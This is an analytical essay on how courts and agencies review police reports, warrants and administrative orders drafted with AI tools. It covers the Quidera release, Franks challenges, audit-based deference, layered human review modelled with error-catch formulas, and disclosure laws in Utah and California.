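Early on 29 October 2026, a state trooper stopped Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The local television station ABC15 reports that the trooper described a car travelling at over 100 mph and a driver with bloodshot eyes who smelled of alcohol. Quidera allegedly showed all six signs of impairment on an eye-movement test, and the trooper found open containers in the car. The trooper's statement ended by disclosing that the AI tool Truleo had helped generate it and that all the facts were "based solely on the officer's account".

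That original account was not in the file. Fenzel wrote that without it, and without knowing how much AI had contributed, he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations. He concluded that he could not determine probable cause "at this time" and released Quidera. He did not find that any statement was false, and he said the case could still go forward, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Quidera later faced charges and missed his court date on 12 November.

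The same day, police in the nearby town of Gilbert arrested a woman whose family said she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer acknowledged using Draft One and stated that the report, after a detailed review and any necessary edits, accurately recounted what the officer remembered.

Fenzel rejected the felony charge of aggravated assault for a reason unrelated to AI. The offence required a reasonable fear of imminent injury, but the police narrative included no specific threats or movement towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage. On those charges, he added that "the weight of evidence is limited" because he had little information about AI's part in the narrative, according to ABC15. The county attorney's office then referred the charges to Gilbert's own prosecutor.

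AI use led to a release only in Quidera's case. The officers' wording may explain some of the difference, since the Gilbert officer claimed to have reviewed the draft and the trooper's disclosure mentioned no review. The evidence also differed. The Gilbert officers arrived after the incident and interviewed witnesses, whose words a body camera can record, while the trooper relied heavily on a smell and the look of a driver's eyes, which no audio recording could confirm.

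### Whether Fenzel punished disclosure

A trooper who used the same tool without disclosing it would probably have persuaded the court, because the alleged facts were ample for probable cause. The trooper in this case had vouched for those facts. A state police representative told ABC News that the trooper remains the author of a report and must check the draft against body-camera footage and submit it to a supervisor. On this view, Fenzel disregarded a witness because of the software used to write up the evidence, and gave other officers a reason to hide their use of AI. Gilbert's police department also said it knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns, so the result may depend on which commissioner is on duty.

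The reply is that an officer's word is valuable because the officer has personal knowledge, and a drafting tool can add things the officer doesn't know. ABC News' *Police officers are using AI to write crime reports* describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose AI draft included a colleague's remark about the colour of a car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. He could confirm the remark by playing the recording, but he could not honestly present it as his own recollection. Fenzel had no way to tell which details in the trooper's statement came from memory. The department's policy describes what troopers must do, so he could not use it to find out what this one had done.

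Fenzel's concern was sound, but releasing Quidera seems a poor way to resolve it if the trooper was available to answer questions. A short call could have shown whether the trooper remembered the smell of alcohol and the eye test. Courts can also make hiding AI use riskier than disclosing it. A Wisconsin judge sanctioned a district attorney for secretly using AI in filings that got the law wrong, according to CBS News' *Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings*.

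Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office sent police agencies a model disclosure, but admitted that it didn't know exactly what judges wanted. In the disclosure, the officer declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer personally verified the facts. An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign this truthfully, because Draft One writes the first version of the narrative. Fenzel also couldn't learn anything about AI's part in a particular report from a paragraph that was identical in every report.

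Attaching the officer's notes and the first AI draft would be more useful. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep that draft for as long as they keep the final report.

### Deference to the issuing judge

Fenzel was the first to assess the evidence, so he did not have to defer to anyone. A court that reviews a warrant after a search must give great deference to the issuing judge's finding, and it normally considers only the information that judge had. An invented sighting in the affidavit counts in favour of the warrant unless the defence can get it removed.

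The Supreme Court defended this deference in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), partly because strict review afterward might encourage police to avoid seeking warrants. Deference also makes sense if a judge has weighed the facts, since probable cause is a practical judgment and careful people can disagree about it.

Deference to a judge's approval makes much less sense if nobody has weighed the evidence. A reviewing court would ordinarily defer to the 46-second approval in Utah just as it would to one that took an hour. The problem would be worse if software also drafted the judge's findings, because the reviewing court could then be deferring to one AI system's assessment of a text that another had written.

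Courts could use electronic records to limit this. Before deferring, a court could check when the judge opened the application and whether the judge wrote the finding. If the records showed that the judge could not have read the affidavit, the court could assess probable cause afresh. This would extend the reasoning in *Decker* to unread warrants that look complete.

### Proving that an affidavit was false

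Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge the facts in an affidavit. The affidavit in that case said police had spoken to two people at Jerome Franks's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. His lawyers said both would testify that the named officers had never spoken to them, and that anything they might have told another officer was somewhat different from what the affidavit reported.

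The Supreme Court held that a defendant is entitled to a hearing only after a substantial preliminary showing that the affiant included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the finding of probable cause depended on it. A negligent or innocent mistake is not enough. The defendant has to identify the false passage and offer proof, such as sworn statements from witnesses.

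If the defendant then proves the claim at the hearing, the court removes the false material and asks whether the rest of the affidavit shows probable cause. If it doesn't, the court voids the warrant and excludes the evidence. In many places, defendants can also rely on facts the affiant left out. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, Resch advises defence lawyers to add those facts, such as other candidates in a face search, before testing the affidavit.

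Suppose Detective Reyes had sworn to the unchecked AI draft in the pharmacy case. Daniel Hart could produce the warehouse time sheet and swear he carried no bag into the building. The finding of probable cause plainly depended on the bag. But he would still have to show what Reyes knew. If she honestly believed the draft, she might seem merely careless, and the false statement would stay in the affidavit.

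*Franks* was designed to deter dishonest officers, but an AI drafting tool can produce a falsehood that nobody intended. Many courts test for recklessness by asking whether the affiant had serious doubts or obvious reasons for doubt, and an officer who never reads a draft may have no doubts about it. A court could still reasonably find the oath itself reckless, because swearing to facts without reading or checking them disregards whether they are true.

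An audit trail would make this much easier to prove. It could show that the bag first appeared in the AI draft, that nothing in the input mentioned it, and that Reyes submitted the draft without opening the recording. Without it, Hart could not rule out that an undisclosed witness had reported the bag. He needs the stored draft to make the preliminary showing, but a court may refuse to order its release until he has made that showing.

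Resch suggests treating AI output like a tip from an informant and asking about its basis, its reliability and any independent support. That works well when a judge assesses probable cause. But it could shield false AI output from challenge under *Franks*, which allows challenges to the affiant's falsehoods but not to those of an informant outside the government. Prosecutors might argue that Reyes had only passed on the tool's output. A court should reject that argument, because the police chose the tool, supplied its input and could have checked its output before anyone swore to it.

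### AI use that nobody discloses

A defendant cannot challenge an AI system without knowing that the police used one. Resch gives the example of a robbery video in which the getaway car's number plate is blurred. An investigator uses enhancement software to produce a readable plate, and police trace the car to its owner. The police report may record only that an officer "observed" the number. If a search then turns up stolen goods, the case against the owner looks strong, and the report does not show that it began with a doubtful enhancement.

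Enhancement software can invent detail that is missing from an image. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington trial court excluded AI-enhanced video after accepting evidence that the software had added false image detail. The defence had offered that video, so the court knew about the software and could question an expert on how it worked. A judge reading an affidavit about an "observed" number plate would have no reason to ask whether software had enhanced the image.

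Courts sometimes learn about the use of AI by chance from other evidence. Judge Sara Ellis saw an immigration agent using ChatGPT for a report in body camera footage. The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns* reports that it was unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security had any policy on agents' use of AI. Defence lawyers can look for subtler signs, such as a confident identification from a video where the face is indistinct, or a file name containing "enhanced". Resch advises them to ask which tools handled the material and in what order, because a general request for reports will not reveal an unrecorded step.

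AI output differs most clearly from human testimony when records are lost. A court can call an officer as a witness years later, and the officer may remember what happened. If an agency deletes a prompt or an intermediate image, there may be no way to reconstruct it. Courts could refuse to give weight to AI output when the agency failed to keep the records needed to test it. That rule would also have to cover undisclosed AI use, or agencies that disclosed their use would be worse off than those that did not.

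### Questioning the official who decided

People who challenge administrative orders face a different barrier. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards disputed the maximum charges the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. A lower court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court said he should never have had to answer, because courts do not question judges about how they reached their judgments and should show administrative officials the same respect.

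In 1936, in an earlier decision in the same dispute, the Court had held that the official responsible for deciding must personally consider the evidence, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first. When the law requires a full hearing, an official who approves AI recommendations without opening the files would probably breach that rule, but *Morgan* usually prevents the recipient of an order from asking her whether she read them.

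Courts can sometimes question officials about how they reached a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed this after a strong showing of bad faith, or when the official had given no findings that a court could review. In 2019, it rejected the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, relying partly on evidence from outside the official record.

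The reasons for *Morgan* apply only weakly to software. Rerunning a model does not take a senior official away from other work or make colleagues less frank with each other. If an agency has stored the file, prompt, settings and model version, a court can let an expert repeat the run and change one fact, as the official did with the café owner's name. Asking the model to explain its output would be a poor substitute, because the explanation may not reflect how the model produced it.

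Prompts are harder to classify. If a licensing official typed "find grounds to cancel this licence", the agency could argue that *Morgan* or the privilege for internal deliberations protects the prompt because it reveals her purpose. But the prompt is also an instruction that shaped the order. A judge could read it privately and release it if it affected the outcome. An access log raises fewer difficulties because it can show, without revealing the official's thoughts, that she never opened a file.

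### When the supplier keeps the method secret

Even if a court is willing to look inside a system, the agency may not own it. The Houston school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS's software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and the company treated its method as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers argued that they could not check whether their scores were correct.

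The district did not verify the scores either. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got more access to the software than any teacher would have had and still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores, so a known mistake could remain in place.

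The federal judge accepted that SAS could keep its secrets. But he found that the district might still have violated the teachers' right to due process, because they had no meaningful way to detect an error that could lead to their dismissal. If the secrecy made a fair process impossible, he reasoned, the remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals. He let the due process claim go to trial and rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

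The judge's approach protects a supplier's property without giving the agency a reason to ignore mistakes. Other courts have tolerated more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret risk score at sentencing if they received warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. A New Jersey appeals court was stricter in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) and ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the face recognition search that had led police to him.

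A court may not need the supplier's secrets when the system is a language model. A judge could learn almost nothing from the model's code and billions of numerical settings about why it recommended one cancellation. The judge would learn more from the prompt, the file and the results of repeated runs, which the supplier could provide under a confidentiality order. Repeated runs are possible only if the supplier still has the version that produced the order, so an agency should require its supplier to keep old versions available for at least as long as people can appeal.

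### Reviewing the reasons or auditing the system

US courts traditionally review an administrative order by reading the agency's reasons and comparing them with the record. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), an agency generally has to defend an order on the grounds it gave at the time. This keeps officials from inventing a better justification after someone sues. The rule is a weaker safeguard when a language model can write a persuasive justification before the order is issued.

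*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a standard called "deference to audit". Courts would verify that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would give less weight to the agency's claims of expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to a model would count as amending the rule it applies and would require a new legal process.

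Caputo argues that courts often check procedure because generalist judges cannot easily assess technical decisions, and that years of added procedure have made government slow and hard to understand. Revising one number in an air pollution standard took three years. Federal agencies now report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. One good evaluation of an AI system could inform the review of many decisions.

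Suppose a benefits agency demands US$3,800 from Maria Lopez because its system added the wages of another person with the same name to her file. The system is right in 97% of cases and has passed its audit. The order's stated reason is that an employer reported wages she did not declare, which would justify the demand if the wages were hers.

A judge who read only that explanation would uphold the demand. If the judge also read the employer's report, the different date of birth would reveal the error within minutes. The traditional method works for Lopez as long as the agency produces the documents along with the reasons.

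The person appealing would lose if the judge deferred to the audit on the facts of her case. The audit's 97% figure also overstates how often the agency would be right in court. If the system issued 100,000 demands a year, 3,000 would be wrong. If half of the people who received wrong demands appealed, and 2% of the others did, the court would see 1,500 wrong demands and 1,940 correct ones. About 44% of the demands in front of the judge would be wrong, even though the audit was accurate.

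The system can also work badly for one group even when its average accuracy is high. If nine in ten recipients have distinctive names and the system is right for 99% of them, it can reach 97% overall while being right for only 79% of everyone else. A useful audit would report the result for common names separately, so that Lopez's lawyer would know where to look and the judge would know not to rely on the average.

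Audits are better at finding faults that no single file reveals, such as the effect of Amina Yusuf's name on the recommendation to cancel her café's licence. But the auditor would have to be independent of the agency and the supplier, and choose the files without giving the advance warning that FBI field offices got.

US law on drug-detection dogs suggests a way to combine the two methods. Under *Florida v. Harris*, a dog's certification can support a presumption that its alerts are reliable, but the defendant may challenge the training or the circumstances of the particular alert. Courts could treat an independent audit the same way. Once Lopez produced specific evidence that the wages belonged to someone else, the presumption would end and the agency would have to prove the debt from its records. If the supplier had changed the name-matching component after the audit, the agency should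 get no presumption for the new version.

### What a later ruling can undo

| Effect of a wrong order | What a court can do later | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| A debt the person did not owe | Cancel the debt and order a refund | A home lost because the rent went unpaid |
| A cancelled licence | Restore the licence | Customers who went elsewhere |
| An unfair sentence | Order a new sentencing hearing | Extra time already spent in prison |
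| An unlawful search | Exclude the evidence from a trial | The privacy of the home |
| A wrongful arrest | Order release and perhaps damages | The days in jail |

Arizona's appeals court used one of these remedies in September 2026. It ordered a new sentencing hearing for Gabriel Horcasitas, who had been convicted of manslaughter, because the trial judge had considered an AI-generated video in which the dead victim appeared to address the court. The new hearing can correct the error fairly well if it happens before he has served longer than a fair sentence.

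An arrest is harder to put right. In 2019, a face recognition search led New Jersey police to Nijeer Parks over an incident in a town he says he had never visited. Resch reports that Parks went to jail and spent months fighting the charges before they were dismissed. A court can award money in such cases, but the person has to bring a separate lawsuit and may lose because the officers have immunity.

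Excluding evidence helps only people who face charges. If officers searched Hart's apartment and found nothing, there would be no trial and no evidence to exclude, even though he would have the strongest complaint. Even when there is a trial, the good-faith rule may let prosecutors use what the officers found.

A mistaken refusal can also do lasting harm. If the trooper's account of Quidera was accurate, Fenzel released a man who had driven drunk at over 100 mph, and a later finding of probable cause could not undo any crash he caused in the meantime.

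Courts can prevent some of this by suspending an order while they review it, as already happens with tax bills disputed in the US Tax Court. A judge can also let a business keep trading during an appeal if that would not endanger the public. A person facing a surprise search has no chance to ask for such a pause.

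## Dividing the checks among several people

A later ruling cannot undo a search, so the checks that protect people best have to come before it. An agency can divide these checks among several people, but a second person adds much less if she relies on the first.

### A sequence of five checks

| Person | Must see | Records | Must stop the order if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter (for a warrant, the affiant) | The whole case file, the original recordings and the AI draft | A source for every statement, which statements are inferences, and what AI wrote | A statement has no source, or the source does not support it |
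| Second person, from outside the investigation | The same file and the list of statements, without the drafter's notes | The words, page or minute of recording behind each important statement, and any fact that points the other way | She cannot find the support, or she finds an omitted fact that could change the decision |
| Lawyer | The corrected statements and the official text of each law or ruling | The passage that supports the order and the best ruling against it | An authority does not exist or does not fit, or no fact meets one of the legal requirements |
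| Issuing authority | The application, any source on request, and every doubt the others still have | The decisive fact, the reasons, and the time of opening the file | The facts do not meet the legal standard, or nobody can say where an important one came from |
| Outside auditor | Complete files, with AI drafts, for orders picked at random | Each defect and which earlier check should have caught it | She finds a fault likely to recur, in which case the agency stops using the tool or template |

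In the pharmacy burglary, Detective Reyes is the drafter. The second person could be a detective from another unit, who receives the eight statements without Reyes's notes. To check the clerk's sighting, she has to find the recording and write down the clerk's exact words and the minute at which they occur, which she could not have copied from the draft. A ticked box would be much weaker evidence that she had checked, as the FBI found when supervisors signed for Woods files that did not support the applications.

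The lawyer, who might be a prosecutor or the agency's own counsel, should start from the corrected facts, because an authority that fits the first draft may no longer fit them. Besides checking each authority as the Gujarat instructions require, she has to look for rulings such as *Wilson* that Hart, if present, would have cited.

The application should probably tell the judge what doubts the earlier checkers had, but not that they approved it. Their doubts show her where to look, whereas seeing two signatures may make her read less carefully. Leaving the space for doubts blank would imply approval, so the form should require the second person to name the weakest statement every time.

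The auditor picks orders after officers have carried them out and gives no warning. Her sample should include searches that found nothing, because no defendant will challenge those in court.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an agency issues N orders, and a share p of them are defective. Each of k reviewers catches a defective order with probability d and lets the rest through. If the reviewers work independently, the expected number of defective orders that take effect is

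N × p × (1 − d)^k

With 10,000 orders, 2% of them defective, and reviewers who each catch 60%, the results are as follows.

| Reviewers | Defective orders that take effect |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| One | 80 |
| Two, working independently | 32 |
| Two, but the second follows the first | 80 |

These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many defective warrants a reviewer catches. A court or agency could measure its own d by giving reviewers test applications with known defects.

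The estimate of 32 is also too low, because some defects are hard for anyone to see, and two reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same orders. Suppose 100 of the 200 have defects that are easy to spot, such as a wrong address, and each reviewer catches 95% of those. The other 100 have defects that are hard to spot, such as an invented sighting, and each reviewer catches only 25%. One reviewer still catches 60% overall and misses 80. But 75 of those 80 are hard to spot, so a second reviewer with the same catch rates leaves about 57.

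A second reviewer with a different task would do better. If she opened the recordings and caught 70% of the hard defects, fewer than 28 defects would remain, even if she caught none of the easy ones.

Reviewers also stop sound orders by mistake. If each wrongly stops 5% of the sound orders they see, the first reviewer holds up 490 of them while catching 120 defective ones, so about four out of five of that reviewer's stops are mistaken. The second catches another 48 defective orders and holds up about 466 more sound ones. These mistakes are tolerable if the drafter can answer the reviewer's question the same morning, but they waste a lot of time if the whole application has to start again.

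If both reviewers examine every order separately, the agency can also estimate how many defective orders neither of them caught. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If each reviewer catches 120 defective orders and 72 are on both lists, the estimated total is 120 × 120 ÷ 72, or 200. Together the reviewers caught 168, so they both missed about 32.

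If the second reviewer copies the first, both lists contain the same 120 orders. The estimated total is then 120, and the agency concludes that it caught everything, although 80 defective orders took effect. Defects that are hard to spot also lower the estimate, to about 149 in the example with two kinds of defect. So the method gives only a minimum, and it does so only if the reviewers hide their answers from each other.

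### What the hours buy

Utah's judges typically spent about three minutes on an order. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 orders takes 500 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. At thirty minutes an order, it takes 5,000 hours, the work of about three people. Having a second reviewer also check each order doubles the hours.

Reviewers would not catch the same share of errors at both speeds. Three minutes may be enough to notice a missing date, but a reviewer could hardly find a recording, listen to the passage and read the rest of the file in that time.

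If each review takes thirty minutes and catches 60% of defects, the first reviewer works about 42 hours for each defective order she stops. The second works about 104 hours because fewer defects are left to find, or about 213 if half the defects are hard to catch. An agency might reasonably refuse to spend 100 hours preventing one wrong parking fine, but that time seems modest for preventing a wrong search of a family's home.

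A random audit takes less work, but the agency learns little from a small one. Suppose 80 of the 10,000 orders got through with defects, and the auditor recognises every defect she sees. In a sample of 100 orders, she would have about a 45% chance of finding none. In a sample of 500, she would expect to find four and have less than a 2% chance of finding none, but at two hours a file the audit would take 1,000 hours. Even finding no defects in 500 orders would only suggest that fewer than about 60 of the 10,000 were defective.

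### Giving the second check to another AI system

An AI system could read all 10,000 orders at little cost and would not tire towards the end of a shift. The formula treats it like any other reviewer, so its value depends on how many defects it catches that the human reviewer misses.

A second system needs the audio and the whole file, because if it received only Reyes's draft and the AI summary, it would find that they agree about the clerk. A checker from the same supplier as the drafting tool may also repeat the drafting tool's mistakes. A different model probably helps, although models trained on much the same text may misread the same slang or accent.

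The human reviewer may also check less carefully if an AI has checked first. Suppose the AI checker catches half of the 200 defects, leaving 100. If the human still caught 60% of those, 40 would remain. But if she trusts the checker's approval and catches only 20%, 80 would remain. That is as many as if she had worked alone, but the agency would have paid for a second check and would be more confident in the results.

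For this reason, an AI checker should be able to stop an order but never to release one. It should point to the sentence that may be wrong and the relevant place in the file, without giving an overall verdict. The human checker should enter her own findings before she sees the AI's. The false alarm rate also needs a limit. At 5%, the AI would flag 490 sound orders, and people who dismiss hundreds of false warnings will also dismiss a correct one.

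### Britain's double approval

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance. A minister first decides whether to issue an interception warrant, which allows an agency to read or listen to someone's communications. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must also approve the warrant before it takes effect. For police hacking, which the law calls equipment interference, a chief officer makes the first decision instead of a minister. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) supports the Commissioners and inspects the agencies.

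The Commissioners rarely refuse applications. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that they refused 13 that year, including one of 3,059 interception warrants and eight of 3,036 targeted equipment interference warrants. IPCO took the previous year's similarly low figures as a sign of careful applications and rigorous review (*Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*), but refusals would be just as rare if the Commissioners simply trusted the minister.

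Refusals alone are a poor measure, though, because a Commissioner can ask questions before deciding. In 2024, Commissioners sought outside clarification 93 times, and in most of those cases the agency supplied enough information or revised the application. That number is still small compared with the more than 7,000 applications.

IPCO's staff also decide requests for communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and where, but not what they said. Of 320,539 decisions in 2024, staff rejected only 65 requests but sent back 29,129, about one in eleven, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data were necessary. Inaccuracy was among the reasons 3,639 times. Reviewers who can easily return an application will do so far more often than they refuse one, so an agency that wants to know whether its reviewers are doing their job should count returns.

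The two approvals are not independent in the formula's sense. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Commissioner starts from the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and reviews them using the principles courts use to review official decisions. Both approvals also depend heavily on the agency's account of the facts, so a plausible invention in the application could pass both. The arrangement is better suited to catching a weak justification or a request that goes further than necessary.

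IPCO's inspectors partly fill this gap. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and a new computer system will let Commissioners mark warrants for them to examine. But inspectors can only check what they are allowed to see. In 2023, the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the Commissioner did not get them until September 2024. An outside auditor of AI-produced orders would need a legal right to see the file.

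All this costs £15.31 million in the 2025/26 budget year, about 4% less than the year before. That is roughly £50 for each application IPCO handles, though a warrant surely costs far more than a data request. IPCO has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or make the police wait longer. It has begun to look at AI tools for its own work, and says it will keep a human in the loop and not outsource its decisions to them.

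### Two people for a biometric match

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's two-person rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organisation, and one may be the person who operates the system. In Kimberlee Williams's case, two people looked, and both saw only that she resembled the suspect.

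A wrong match tends to be hard to catch by comparing faces alone. The rule would protect people better if one reviewer compared the images without knowing which candidate the software preferred, and the other looked for evidence of where that person was at the time. The Act does not require this, although its requirement that each person verify the match "separately" is at least a reason not to let the second reviewer see the first one's answer.

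*Article 14* also makes a large exception to the rule, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The safeguard can thus be missing where a wrong match leads to an arrest. An exception is reasonable when officers are looking for a missing child or an armed man and have no second trained person on duty, but a burglary detective loses very little by waiting a day for a second opinion. A country could limit the exception to the first kind of case, since the Act does not require it to go further.

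### Queensland's camera fines

The Australian state of Queensland uses a chain of human reviewers on a much larger scale. Roadside cameras photograph drivers, and an image-recognition system looks for people holding phones or not wearing seatbelts properly. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports the figures for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
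|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by a person at the company that runs the system | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by two people at the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The AI mainly discards images and cannot issue a fine by itself. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 579,000 hours to review all 208.4 million assessments, but 7,500 hours to review 2.7 million. Nobody looks at most of what the AI discards, so it may miss many offences, but a missed offence doesn't cause an unjust fine.

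The human checks change the outcome. Company staff dropped about 95% of what the AI sent them, and about one in six of the cases that reached the revenue office did not end in a fine. Some of those cases may have failed for reasons unrelated to the image. The published totals combine the two officers' decisions, so they don't show how often the officers disagreed. Nor do they show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong.

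This job is easier than checking a warrant, partly because every reviewer can see the photograph, which is most of the evidence, whereas a judge usually reads a description of evidence kept elsewhere. The driver can also contest the fine in court. An automated crop protects people's identity by hiding irrelevant details from the company's staff, which should also make it harder for the staff to react to who the driver is.

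The transport department audits the AI's results against human assessments every week, but the Queensland Audit Office criticised the department for never having done a full ethical risk assessment, so it cannot be sure it has found all the risks. Several reviewers may confirm that a passenger's belt is in the wrong place without any of them asking whether the passenger had a medical reason.

### Disclosure and the first draft

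These reviewers can't trace an AI error unless they know that AI wrote the text. California and Utah now require police to disclose when it did.

Utah's law came first and took effect in May 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer in any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI. The author must certify that they have read the document and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require police to keep the AI's draft, so a reviewer may learn that AI was used but have no way to find out what it contributed.

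California goes further. AGORA's *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)*, an unofficial copy of the statute, sets out four duties:

- The report must name each AI program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, defined as the initial text produced solely by AI, for as long as it keeps the report.
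- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video or audio went into it.

A reviewer could use these records to compare the first draft with the signed report. If the two were identical, she would have good reason to ask whether the officer had read the draft, though the match wouldn't prove that the officer hadn't.

The statute also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. That seems fair, since an officer should not have to answer for words she deleted.

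California's audit trail need not include the prompt, the model version or the edits between the first draft and the last. The law applies to systems that draft from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types a sentence into a chatbot and asks for a narrative, as the immigration agent in Chicago did, might fall outside it. A warrant affidavit might too, because the duties concern an "official report". Utah's broader phrase, "other law enforcement record", would more easily cover both.

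Neither law requires anyone other than the author to check the text before a judge relies on it. The stored draft is mainly useful afterwards, to a defence lawyer or an auditor. An agency could make the draft more useful, at almost no extra cost, by giving it to the second person in the sequence.

Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by making each police agency publish which safeguards its AI tools offer and whether officers may switch them off. The bill's examples of safeguards include requiring a minimum amount of human editing and inserting obvious errors into drafts. A breach would not have kept any evidence out of court. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but in March the House struck the clause that would have made it law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

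### Refusing AI drafts altogether

Some authorities have decided that no set of reviewers is good enough. In 2024, for example, King County prosecutors decided to reject AI-written police narratives. In a memo that the Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes, Chief Deputy Prosecutor Daniel J. Clark noted that officers must edit the narrative and vouch for it under penalty of perjury, but wrote that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". He expected hard defects, for which d in the formula is low and a second reader adds little. The remaining option is to reduce p, the share of orders that arrive with a defect.

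San Diego's police reached the same position in a different way. In December 2025 they told officers in a memo that the department had authorised no AI tools for report writing, and Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* connects that memo with California's new law. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), an order issued in June, is more explicit and authorises no generative AI program to write "a police report, search warrant, or any other official document". The order's reasons are that the output is unreliable and that an outside system might later reveal details about victims, witnesses or suspects to other users. Officers may still use technology with AI components that the city has separately approved.

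A ban on AI drafting is cheap to run and easy to understand, and it removes the errors that only a drafting tool would introduce. It may also sacrifice less time than suppliers suggest, because AI drafts did not make report writing any faster in the one randomised trial.

A ban on AI drafting leaves the other problems in place. Officers made false and careless statements long before they had language models, and the ban doesn't cover a face search or an AI summary used earlier in the investigation. An officer who uses a chatbot anyway has a reason to hide it, which would leave no disclosure and no stored draft. One officer who replied to Police1's question compared the tools to calculators and considered each day of delay a waste, and colleagues who agree may not wait for permission. Both authorities could also relax their rules later, since Clark's office made its decision "for now" and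 San Diego's order allows for exceptions.

For warrant affidavits, a temporary ban makes sense where a department cannot test its drafting tool. A department that can test the tool, keep every draft and pay for a second reader might produce affidavits with fewer false statements than one that relies on its officers' memory, but no study has compared the two.

### Matching the checks to the harm

Putting every order through the full sequence of checks would be slow and expensive, and most orders don't need it. How much checking an order gets should depend on how severe the harm would be if it were wrong, how reversible the order is, and how much harm a delay would do.

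| Order | Checks before it takes effect | Checks afterwards | What the choice costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine or fixed fee | Automated checks, and a quick human look if the facts need interpreting | Random audit and an easy objection | Some people pay a wrong fine because they never object |
| Tax or benefit demand | Drafter traces the facts, and a lawyer approves the template once | Second person reviews cases where the recipient did not reply, before the agency collects | Slower collection, and more staff where silence is common |
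| Licence cancellation | All of them, with notice to the holder | Larger random audit | Weeks of delay, during which an unsafe business may stay open |
| Home search that can wait | All of them | Random audit, including searches that found nothing | Several hours of skilled work, and a risk that evidence moves |
| Urgent search or blood test | Drafter traces the main facts, and the judge questions the drafter by telephone | The second person and the lawyer review every case within days | More wrong orders take effect, and a later review cannot undo the search |

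Reviewing minor orders more briefly can save a lot of time. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 orders are small fines and 1,000 are home searches, with 2% of each defective. Giving every order two thirty-minute reviews would take 10,000 hours and, if the reviewers worked independently, leave 32 defective orders. Giving each fine one three-minute review and each search both long reviews would take 1,450 hours. If a three-minute review catches only 30% of defects, 126 wrong fines and about three wrong searches would get through. The agency would save 8,550 hours and miss about 97 more wrong fines. Most people would probably accept that if refunds were prompt, but someone should make the decision openly and sign it.

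The type of order is only a rough guide to severity, so an order should move up a level if there are signs that the recipient is poor or ill.

Urgency is the easiest of the three to exaggerate. In urgent cases, British law lets an agency start some surveillance before a Judicial Commissioner has seen the warrant. The commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it. In 2024, about 9% of interception warrants (264) and about 19% of equipment interference warrants (565) were urgent. Those shares may be justified, because the chance to hack a device may be brief. But IPCO has also had to handle a growing number of data requests that police graded as Priority 2, a category meant only for urgent operational needs, and each one took staff away from other work.

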